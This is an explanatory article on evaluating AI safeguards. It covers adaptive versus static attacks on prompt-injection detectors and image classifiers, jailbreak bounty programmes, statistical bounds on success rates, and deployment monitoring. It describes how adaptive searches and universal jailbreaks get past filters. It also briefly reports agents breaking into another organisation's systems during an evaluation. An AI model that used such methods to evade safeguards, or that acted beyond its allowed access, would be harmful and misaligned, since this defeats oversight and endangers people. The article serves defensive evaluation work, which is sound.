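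Let g be an attack goal, such as getting a chatbot to answer a particular harmful request, and let A(g) be the set of all attempts at it that the threat model allows. Over n goals, the worst-case attack success rate is

(1/n) × [number of goals g for which at least one attempt in A(g) succeeds].

Evaluators can't try everything in A(g), so they search only part of it. A successful attempt proves that the goal is achievable, but a failed search may only mean that the evaluators missed an attempt that would have worked. The success rate they measure on these goals is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case rate.

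Filters with the same detection rate can have very different worst cases. Suppose the prompt filter's 1,000 test attacks consist of 100 goals, each worded in ten styles, and the filter misses two attacks in every style, for a detection rate of 98%. An attacker who can try every style achieves 20 of the 100 goals if the misses all concern different goals, but only two if they concern the same two goals in every style.

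*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends taking the best attack on each input and then averaging over inputs. Averaging each attack's success rate over all inputs and reporting only the highest would give 2% in both cases here. Even the 20% figure covers only the ten listed styles.

### Retries

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a probability p of passing the filter, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes is

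1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the prompt filter's miss rate of 2%, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

Real attempts are not independent. A filter with fixed weights and a fixed threshold normally classifies the same prompt the same way every time, and if it blocks one prompt, it often blocks near-copies too. Goals also differ in difficulty. If half the goals had a 4% chance of success per attempt and the other half had none, the average would still be 2%, but 50 attempts per goal would achieve only about 44% of the goals.

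An attacker who finds out which prompts pass can improve the next ones, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. But the service may suspend accounts after several flags, which limits how often anyone can try. Because these effects oppose each other, developers have to measure the success rate after 50 attempts; they can't calculate it from the miss rate on a test set.

### Earlier failures with images

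Researchers first learned this with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In a common test, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change.

The standard attack follows the classifier's gradient, which shows how small changes to the pixels would affect its error. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, and found that seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless. The misclassified images still existed, but the standard attack couldn't find them. The researchers then adapted their attacks to each defence, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

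One defence altered each image at random before classifying it. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under the attacks they ran, but they had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran that attack, and accuracy fell to zero. They could not refute the claims for the other two defences, both of which relied on training the classifier on adversarial examples.

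Developers then began running adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers still broke all thirteen defences they selected, reducing accuracy substantially below what the developers had claimed. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The researchers chose the thirteen for variety rather than at random, but didn't drop any because of its result. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated.

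Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It automatically runs four attacks that need no tuning. They applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded 10 points. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

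*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field. Each entry shows the accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, the lowest accuracy under any known attack. The organisers mark results that may be unreliable and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. They exclude some types of defence, including randomised ones, because standard attacks tend to fail on these even when the classifier is no more robust.

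A model's accuracy under AutoAttack can be very close to its accuracy under the best known attack. The top model in the paper's main ranking had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack. The gap can be much larger for a randomised defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies of 61.8% and 47.9% on two datasets under AutoAttack, which fell to about 11% and 14% under adaptive attacks.

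### Twelve defences for language models

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are harder to search for automatically than altered images, because words can't change by tiny amounts and small edits have unpredictable effects. Many developers have therefore tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences with stronger attacks. Some add instructions to the prompt, while others train the model on known attacks, run a separate detector, or check for a secret signal that an attack would disturb. For most of the twelve, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

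For each of the twelve defences, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work from four kinds: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive search.

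Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors, the type closest to the prompt filter. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model uses software tools to do office and travel tasks while reading data that contains injections. An attack succeeded if the model did what the attacker wanted. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with an adaptive search of up to 800 queries per case, for two language models from 2025.

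| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

With Gemini, the search succeeded in at least 90% of cases against three detectors and in 71% against PIGuard. PIGuard would have seemed perfect if tested only with the fixed attack. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a detector, so that test could not measure what any detector contributed.

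The first row matters because an attack must both get past the detector and persuade the model. PromptGuard lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by only 6 points with Gemini and not at all with GPT-5 Mini, while PIGuard lowered it by 29 and 26 points. The Protect AI figures leave out some attack goals that its redactions made impossible, which may be why its 81% is higher than the rate without a detector. With 80 cases, PIGuard's 71% has a confidence interval of roughly 60% to 80%, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

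PIGuard partly resisted the attacks, but it also reduced the share of ordinary user tasks completed with Gemini from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues point out that the detectors might be less robust if their developers tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate.

### Human attackers

The same researchers held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The automated search succeeded on 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both it and the participants attempted. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29.

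This comparison favours the humans, since many people tried independently while the search had only one run at each combination. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The humans' collective 100% is still more relevant for a public service, where one successful attacker may be enough.

The success rate per submission was much lower. In the PromptGuard challenge, it ranged from 1.0% to 23.8% depending on the language model. At 1.0%, 69 independent submissions would have an even chance of at least one success. For five of the six models, the rate was higher with PromptGuard than without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how practised they were. Because the success rate per submission depends heavily on such things, it is a poor measure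 of a defence.

### A study with a smaller gap

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the strongest static attack and of the strongest of six adaptive attacks. With the language model Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the averages was 11.5 percentage points.

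Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running the adaptive attacks on all 420 would have taken too many resources. If those 40 were easier to attack, static attacks would have done better on them too. Running both kinds of attack on the same 40 would have isolated the effect of adaptation. The subset is also too small to give precise estimates. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences with low static attack success rates, but 20 successes in 40 cases give a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 65%.

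The adaptive attacks succeeded much less often than Nasr and colleagues found for some of the same defences. The two studies used different language models and cases, so the results don't show which attacks were stronger. They do show that competent evaluators can measure different adaptive attack success rates for the same defence.

He and colleagues also propose their own defence, RETA, against which the six adaptive attacks have average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75%. These attacks are a more demanding test than a static list, but the history of image defences suggests waiting until outsiders have designed an attack specifically for RETA before relying on these results. A third comparison, *PIArena* (2026), likewise finds that an attack that uses feedback from the defence succeeds significantly more often than static attacks against nearly all the defences tested.

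### What an adaptive benchmark must state

An adaptive attack's success rate means little without a description of the attacker's access and knowledge. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, attackers who can send queries and see scores, and attackers who see only the final output. Their search succeeded against MELON, which uses a secret signal, in 76% of cases without knowledge of how the defence worked and in 95% with it. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries.

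Evaluators separately choose what feedback to give the attacker, which may be the detector's score, only the verdict, or only whether the attack eventually worked. A score lets the attacker recognise progress before any attack succeeds, whereas an attacker who sees only the verdict may have to search almost at random until the first success.

The budget should include the number of queries, the computing time and any human work. Evaluators also have to define an attempt, because a success rate after ten attempts could refer to ten queries, ten conversations or ten complete runs of a search. If they restart a search several times and count a goal as achieved when any run succeeds, they should report the number of restarts.

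The stopping rule affects how to read the query counts. In the test of PIGuard with GPT-5 Mini, successful searches needed a median of 82 queries, but just over half of all searches used their whole budget without success. The median across all cases is therefore more than 800. Reporting only the 82 would make the system look much easier to attack than it was. Evaluators should decide in advance when a search ends, and count every unfinished case as "not achieved within the budget".

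Developers should report both how often attacks pass the filter and how often they achieve their goal, because an altered prompt may pass the filter but no longer lead the chatbot to do anything harmful. Automatic graders can misjudge whether an attack succeeded, and an optimiser will exploit their mistakes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to earn high scores with outputs that were poor evidence of how robust the defence was. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand for this reason.

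Attacks can also break the rules of the test. In the first version of their evaluation, some members of Zhang's team made a programming error that allowed changes ten times larger than the defence's stated limit. The defence's developer found the mistake. In the corrected version, the researchers saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program, a safeguard that would work equally well for prompts.

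Every attack result should appear with a measure of how the defence affects legitimate use, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. As in any other test, developers of a prompt filter should fix the threshold beforehand and report the false positive rate at that threshold. For a system that carries out tasks, He and colleagues also measure how many user tasks it completes with and without an attack. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also includes the delay or extra computation the defence causes and how often it asks the user to approve an action.

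Finally, evaluators should report success as a function of the budget. Suppose an attacker who sees only the prompt filter's verdicts tries to achieve 100 goals, with up to 200 attempts at each:

| Attempts allowed per goal | Goals achieved | Expected number if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 100 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 of 100 | 18 |
| 50 | 31 of 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 45 of 100 | 98 |

The measured curve rises more slowly than the formula predicts because some goals are much harder than others. It is still rising at 200 attempts, so 45% is not the maximum. The interval for the last row, 36% to 55%, is based on the 100 goals rather than the thousands of attempts, because attempts at the same goal are closely related. A developer could claim that an attacker with this access achieved 45% of the goals within 200 attempts, at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. Another team could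 test that claim, but "robust to adaptive attacks" is too vague to test.

### How an adaptive benchmark becomes static

An attack is adaptive only for the filter it was designed against. Evaluators may want to save successful attacks and run them on every later filter, because this takes little effort and gives every filter the same test. But for those later filters the saved attacks are a static set, so the test measures only how well they transfer.

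Suppose the developers add one successful prompt for each of the 45 goals to the training data, and the retrained filter catches 44 of them. The developers could then report a 98% detection rate, but a fresh attack on the new version might still achieve as many goals as the first. Athalye and colleagues therefore say that whenever developers change a defence after an evaluation, an adaptive attack must account for the new version. They compare a final adaptive attack to the final test on held-out data.

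Using a fixed search method causes a milder form of the same problem. AutoAttack generates new images for every classifier, but always with the same four algorithms. Developers who run it repeatedly and keep the best-scoring version of their classifier may end up with a defence that works against those algorithms but few other attacks. RobustBench's column for the best known attack partly addresses this, but only if someone tries other attacks on each entry.

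Developers can still add the saved attacks to the old attacks they run on each version before release, and build a new adaptive attack only for versions they want to make a robustness claim about. However, results from different years will no longer be strictly comparable, because the attackers will have improved too.

### Whether the attackers are realistic

A developer might object that real attackers have limited budgets and can't see a detector's scores. Nasr and colleagues showed the attacker both the score and the verdict in the search against the four detectors. A commercial service would usually show neither, and someone who plants a prompt injection in a web page may never learn what happened to it.

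However, the budgets in that study were within reach of ordinary attackers. With Gemini, the median successful search needed between 21 and 46 queries, depending on the detector. Hiding the scores may not help much if the detector is public, as three of the four were, because an attacker can run a private copy and read its scores. The human participants found hundreds of successful attacks across the detectors without knowing that there might be a defence. But they could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it worked, which many real attackers can't do.

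Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, arguing that a defence is no more robust if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Their argument is convincing for a classifier that attackers can download, but weaker for an online service that suspends an account after five flagged prompts, because the limit on attempts is part of that service's defence. Evaluators of such a service should also test the limit, including what happens when the attacker opens more accounts. Reporting attack success at several attack budgets lets readers choose the budget that fits their own service.

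A filter can also be worth having even if a determined attacker can get past it. Many attackers only copy prompts found online, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block some of these attempts. A static test gives useful evidence of how well a filter stops such attackers. PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate with Gemini from 30% to 0%, while PromptGuard reduced it only to 26%. An operator who mainly wants fewer routine incidents can reasonably choose a filter based on these results. But a good score against copied prompts does not justify relying on the filter to protect something valuable.

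### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because attackers need only one method that works, while developers would have to rule out every method. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack that failed, but the attack received no signal that would have let it improve. The paper concludes that the failure is not evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

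Even a long series of failed attacks leaves some doubt about whether a defence is robust. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract planted secrets from nine configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

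If those attacks had been independent, they would rule out a leak rate above 0.02% per attempt with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.02%, an attacker with 10,000 further attempts would have an 86% chance of causing at least one leak. The attacks also came from one automated attacker, so the calculation doesn't apply to someone who thinks of a different approach. The result is good evidence that the output check was much stronger than the other defences in this test, but it doesn't establish that the check is secure.

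A failed attack is more informative if evaluators have first shown that the attack finds weaknesses they know exist. Zhang and colleagues did this with a modified classifier for which every image had a nearby adversarial example. The attack from the defence's original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness. The developers of a prompt filter could similarly make a copy with a deliberate gap and check whether the attack finds it.

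Mathematical proof can sometimes do more. For image classifiers, certification methods guarantee a minimum robust accuracy, although Croce and colleagues note that this minimum is often far below the true figure. Such a proof requires an exact definition of the allowed changes, which is easy to give for pixels but much harder for rewordings of a prompt. Developers of prompt filters therefore rely mostly on failed attacks as evidence of robustness. That evidence is stronger when the attackers are skilled outsiders who know the design and gain something by succeeding, such as participants in a bounty programme.

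## What red-team programmes and live traffic can show

Developers can measure a classifier in or near deployment in several ways, including bounty programmes. In red-teaming, they invite people to attack their system and record the results. In a silent trial, also called a shadow deployment, the classifier scores live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. After release, developers can count refusals, user appeals and incident reports.

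| Source | What developers observe | What they don't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | attacks that participants found and reported | attacks that nobody found, or that someone found and kept secret |
| Silent trial | the share of real traffic that the classifier would flag | attacks it passed, and how attackers would react to being blocked |
| Refusals after release | the share of traffic that the system blocks | attacks it passed, and which refusals were mistakes |
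| Appeals | false alarms that users contested | false alarms that users put up with, and all missed attacks |
| Incident reports | missed attacks that caused visible harm | missed attacks whose harm nobody noticed or traced to the service |

Developers hold nearly all the data from red-team programmes and live traffic, and they decide what to publish. Outsiders have only the incidents they learn about and the tests they can run themselves.

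### A bounty programme and a public demo

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their Constitutional Classifiers in different ways. They gave red-teamers a prototype and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward of $15,000 was for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to essentially all the questions in a domain.

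About 183 of the 405 people invited actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers derived this estimate from usage logs and the hours 69 participants reported, so it is too high if those participants exaggerated.

Participants submitted 113 reports, 85 of which were valid. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

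The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, so few companies could have deployed it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on synthetic jailbreak attempts, including 5,681 that used techniques they had not used to vary the training data. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers chose the thresholds partly to maximise detection on their jailbreak data, so this result may be slightly optimistic.

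In February 2025 Sharma and colleagues ran a week-long public demo that had eight questions about chemical weapons. It drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. The organisers judged one of those participants' methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

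The 4.4% success rate in the synthetic test does not predict this outcome. If a strategy had an independent 4.4% chance of succeeding on each question, it would succeed on all eight about once in 71 billion tries. But a strategy that defeats the classifiers on one question is likely to work on others, and participants kept improving promising strategies. The synthetic test estimates how often a varied set of prepared attacks succeeds, and the demo tests whether motivated people can find one that works on every question.

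The demo was easier to attack than a live service. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. The developers also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though they could have patched a live service. However, a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a week.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected to making a universal jailbreak the goal, because an attack that works on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert making a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. If someone had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. This argument applies to a novice who needs help with every step, but an expert may need help with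 only one. Reports should therefore include partial successes, as the 2025 paper does.

### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, compared four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The last-generation system has one classifier for prompts and another that evaluates only responses. The exchange classifier evaluates each response together with its prompt. In the two-stage system, a low-compute classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The production-grade system replaces the low-compute classifier with a linear probe on the chatbot's internal activations. For suspicious exchanges, it combines the probe's score with that of a larger classifier.

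They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight at that standard. The intervals below treat each count as a Poisson variable, which assumes that discoveries were independent.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate | Universal jailbreaks |
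|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0 |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0 |

The production-grade system has the lowest rate, but a single discovery is weak evidence for a ranking. At the last-generation system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results suggest that the newer systems are harder to break, but don't show by how much.

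Time to discovery is even harder to compare. The four universal jailbreaks against the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' estimates, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. The five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours each. The only one in the production-grade system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But a single discovery time will usually be longer than the shortest of thirteen, even if the discoveries take equally long on average.

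These times also leave out the hours spent by people who tried and failed. The person who broke the production-grade system needed 30 hours, but all its red-teamers together spent an estimated 1,736. The 30 hours would help a company plan for one skilled attacker, but it would need the total to compare the effort that different testing programmes take.

Red-teaming can also find faults that a test of the classifier alone would miss. In the 2025 programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that faults in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks.

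### How participants affect the rate

A discovery rate depends on who takes part as well as on the classifier. Suppose ten experts send 10,000 queries to the prompt filter and find five vulnerabilities, a rate of 0.5 per thousand. If 190 beginners join them, send another 190,000 queries and find nothing, the rate falls to 0.025 per thousand. This makes the filter look twenty times as robust, although it has not changed.

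Some participants used their access for purposes other than red-teaming, and their queries would have made the rate too low. Cunningham and colleagues tried to limit this effect by counting only participants whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. But this filter also excludes people the classifiers rarely block, who could include the most skilled attackers.

Incentives and conditions also changed between the tests. For the two-stage and production-grade systems, the organisers stopped deducting queries from participants' credits, so participants could send many without running out. They also provided sample questions with marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that got fewer questions answered. The higher reward may attract better attackers, while the lower payments for partial success give people less reason to report it.

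The organisers also replaced four of the eight questions. This could matter a great deal because questions differ in difficulty: in the 2025 programme, the hardest had four successful reports and the easiest had more than thirty. The four systems also protected three different chatbots, although Cunningham and colleagues expected this to have little effect.

A cleaner comparison would randomly assign participants to the old or new system in the same weeks, with the same questions and rewards. Without that, developers should at least report discoveries per participant and per hour alongside discoveries per query.

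### What zero findings mean

Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in the 2025 prototype or in either of the two newest systems. To see what such a result can rule out, suppose that each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

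Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It applies, for example, to the earlier test in which a filter flagged none of 2,995 benign prompts.

The bound depends on what counts as a trial. If the 183 active participants in the 2025 programme were a random sample of possible attackers, zero successes would mean that at most about 1.6% of such attackers could find a universal jailbreak in similar conditions. In the public demo, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found one. At that rate, 183 participants would find none 58% of the time, so a group of this size can miss a weakness that a larger group would find within days.

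Counting queries instead of people gives much tighter bounds, but queries, like retries against the prompt filter, are far from independent trials. If they were independent, the rule would put the two-stage system's rate below about 0.005 per thousand after 569,000 queries without a universal jailbreak.

The demo shows the effect of learning. If participants spread their chats evenly over the week, they completed about 214,000 in the first five days without anyone passing all eight questions. The rule of three would have put the success rate below 1.4 per 100,000 chats, which implies at most about 1.2 expected successes in the remaining two days, but four people succeeded. The early chats were a poor sample of the later ones because participants had to work through the questions in order and the organisers announced cash prizes only on the third day.

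The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find one, after substantial effort and with automated tools. Nobody could have used the programme's queries to calculate an upper limit on the success of people outside it.

### Silent trials and the first week after release

Red-team queries include little ordinary traffic, so developers need live data to find out how often a classifier would refuse ordinary users' queries. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production-grade system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, a figure that helped the researchers estimate the system's running cost.

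They also report the share of production traffic that each system refused in its first week after release:

| System | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 0.050% |

The researchers report 0.05% for the production-grade system as both the silent trial result and its first-week rate. They may have measured the same rate twice, or used one measurement for both figures.

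In this case, the field figures were better than the test figures. Cunningham and colleagues had set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat chats, and both refused a smaller share in production, possibly because more of the live traffic was far removed from weapons and chemistry. Tehabsim and colleagues found the reverse for the jailbreak detectors they tested, so a threshold set on one dataset can produce a higher or lower rate than intended on other traffic.

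Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations (19 conversations) and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. The newer study's 0.073% for the last-generation system is a fairer baseline, and it makes the improvement much smaller. Even that comparison is imperfect, because each system's first week came at a different time and with different traffic.

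A refusal rate also includes attacks that the system rightly blocked, so it isn't a false positive rate. It depends on the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate, and one observed number can't determine all three. The prompt filter flags 1,097 of 100,000 prompts in week 6 and 1,068 in week 7, when it starts missing most of the new attack family. Random variation alone would often produce a difference of that size, and an operator who noticed it might mistake the lower refusal rate for an improvement.

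A silent trial, like a replay of recorded traffic, can measure detection only on attacks aimed at the previous defence. Attackers have had little time to adapt in the first week after release, so measurements from that week have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Looking for attacks that nobody noticed

Reviewers can estimate the number of missed attacks by reading a random sample of the traffic the classifier passed. Suppose they read 3,000 of the 98,903 prompts the prompt filter passes in a normal week and find no attacks. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the passed prompts could be attacks, or about 99 a week. Since the filter catches 98 attacks a week, its detection rate could be as low as 50%.

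To show in this way that the detection rate is at least 90%, they would have to read about 27,000 passed prompts and find no attacks. They would also have to recognise every attack they read, which is hard if the attacker has disguised it. Reading this many prompts may be too expensive, and on many services users' privacy would limit how much staff could read.

A second detector can reduce the reviewing needed to find missed attacks if it makes different mistakes from the first. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and an external classifier were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. Operators could therefore send reviewers the prompts on which a probe and a classifier disagree most. This would find some missed attacks, but the reviewed sample would no longer give an estimate for all traffic, because it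 would leave out attacks that fool both detectors.

Appeals from blocked users can show which legitimate groups a filter obstructs, such as chemists or security researchers, but the number of appeals depends on how easy it is to appeal and how much the user cares. Attackers who get past the filter don't appeal, so a fall in appeals doesn't show whether the filter is missing more or fewer attacks.

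How a product handles a flag also affects what its developer learns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and warns that they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When a monitor of the model's own actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task run through the API stops instead. OpenAI may therefore hear about mistakes more often from one group of users than the other.

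Incident reports are the main source of evidence about attacks that every internal check missed. They arrive late and are more likely to cover harm that is easy to see and trace. Investigators may trace a stolen database back to a prompt injection, while someone who obtained dangerous instructions from a chatbot may never be noticed. A period without reported incidents therefore can't count as zero successes in the rule of three, because nobody knows what share of successful attacks gets reported.

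Developers can replay an incident to test whether a safeguard would have stopped it. After OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. The tests are useful evidence about the recorded actions, but they are the company's own assessment, and a replay can't show what the agents would have tried next if a safeguard had blocked them.

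### Production-derived tests in a system card

Developers also publish test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests built from real conversations, but OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such a set can show whether known problems have improved, but it can't replace a random sample for estimating how often they occur.

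The same kind of selection affects comparisons between models. The card's fixed jailbreak set consists of attacks that automated attackers wrote to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse on it than on attacks chosen without regard to their weaknesses. To test whether Astra's gains went beyond familiar attacks, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. It also ran adaptive attackers over several turns and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget.

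These jailbreak tests, like the ones built from production conversations, measure the model without the classifiers that protect it in deployment. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% is therefore not the detection rate of OpenAI's misuse filters. The complete system may stop many of the requests the model didn't refuse, but how many depends on how often the classifiers miss the same attacks as the model.

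### Tests by a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body rather than a developer, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems provided prohibited information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

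The effort required to break some systems had nevertheless risen sharply. AISI compared two systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to break the older one, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

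The improvement was uneven. AISI found that some recent systems still fell to simple, widely available jailbreaks, and that protection was often much weaker outside biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says experts needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A figure for one well-defended topic therefore doesn't show how well a whole service is protected. Developers also can't assume that a more capable model is safer, since AISI found almost no correlation between capability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

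AISI's seven hours and Anthropic's 30 hours aren't directly comparable, because AISI timed its own experts while the bounty participants reported their own hours, and AISI and Anthropic used different questions and definitions of success. AISI also partners with developers and didn't name the two systems it compared, so outsiders can't match its times to a particular classifier or check them against that developer's claims.

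The expert time needed for an attack can also fall quickly once someone automates the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A time measured before such a tool existed shows how long an attack took at that date, and the developer has to repeat the test with the new tool before using the old figure again.
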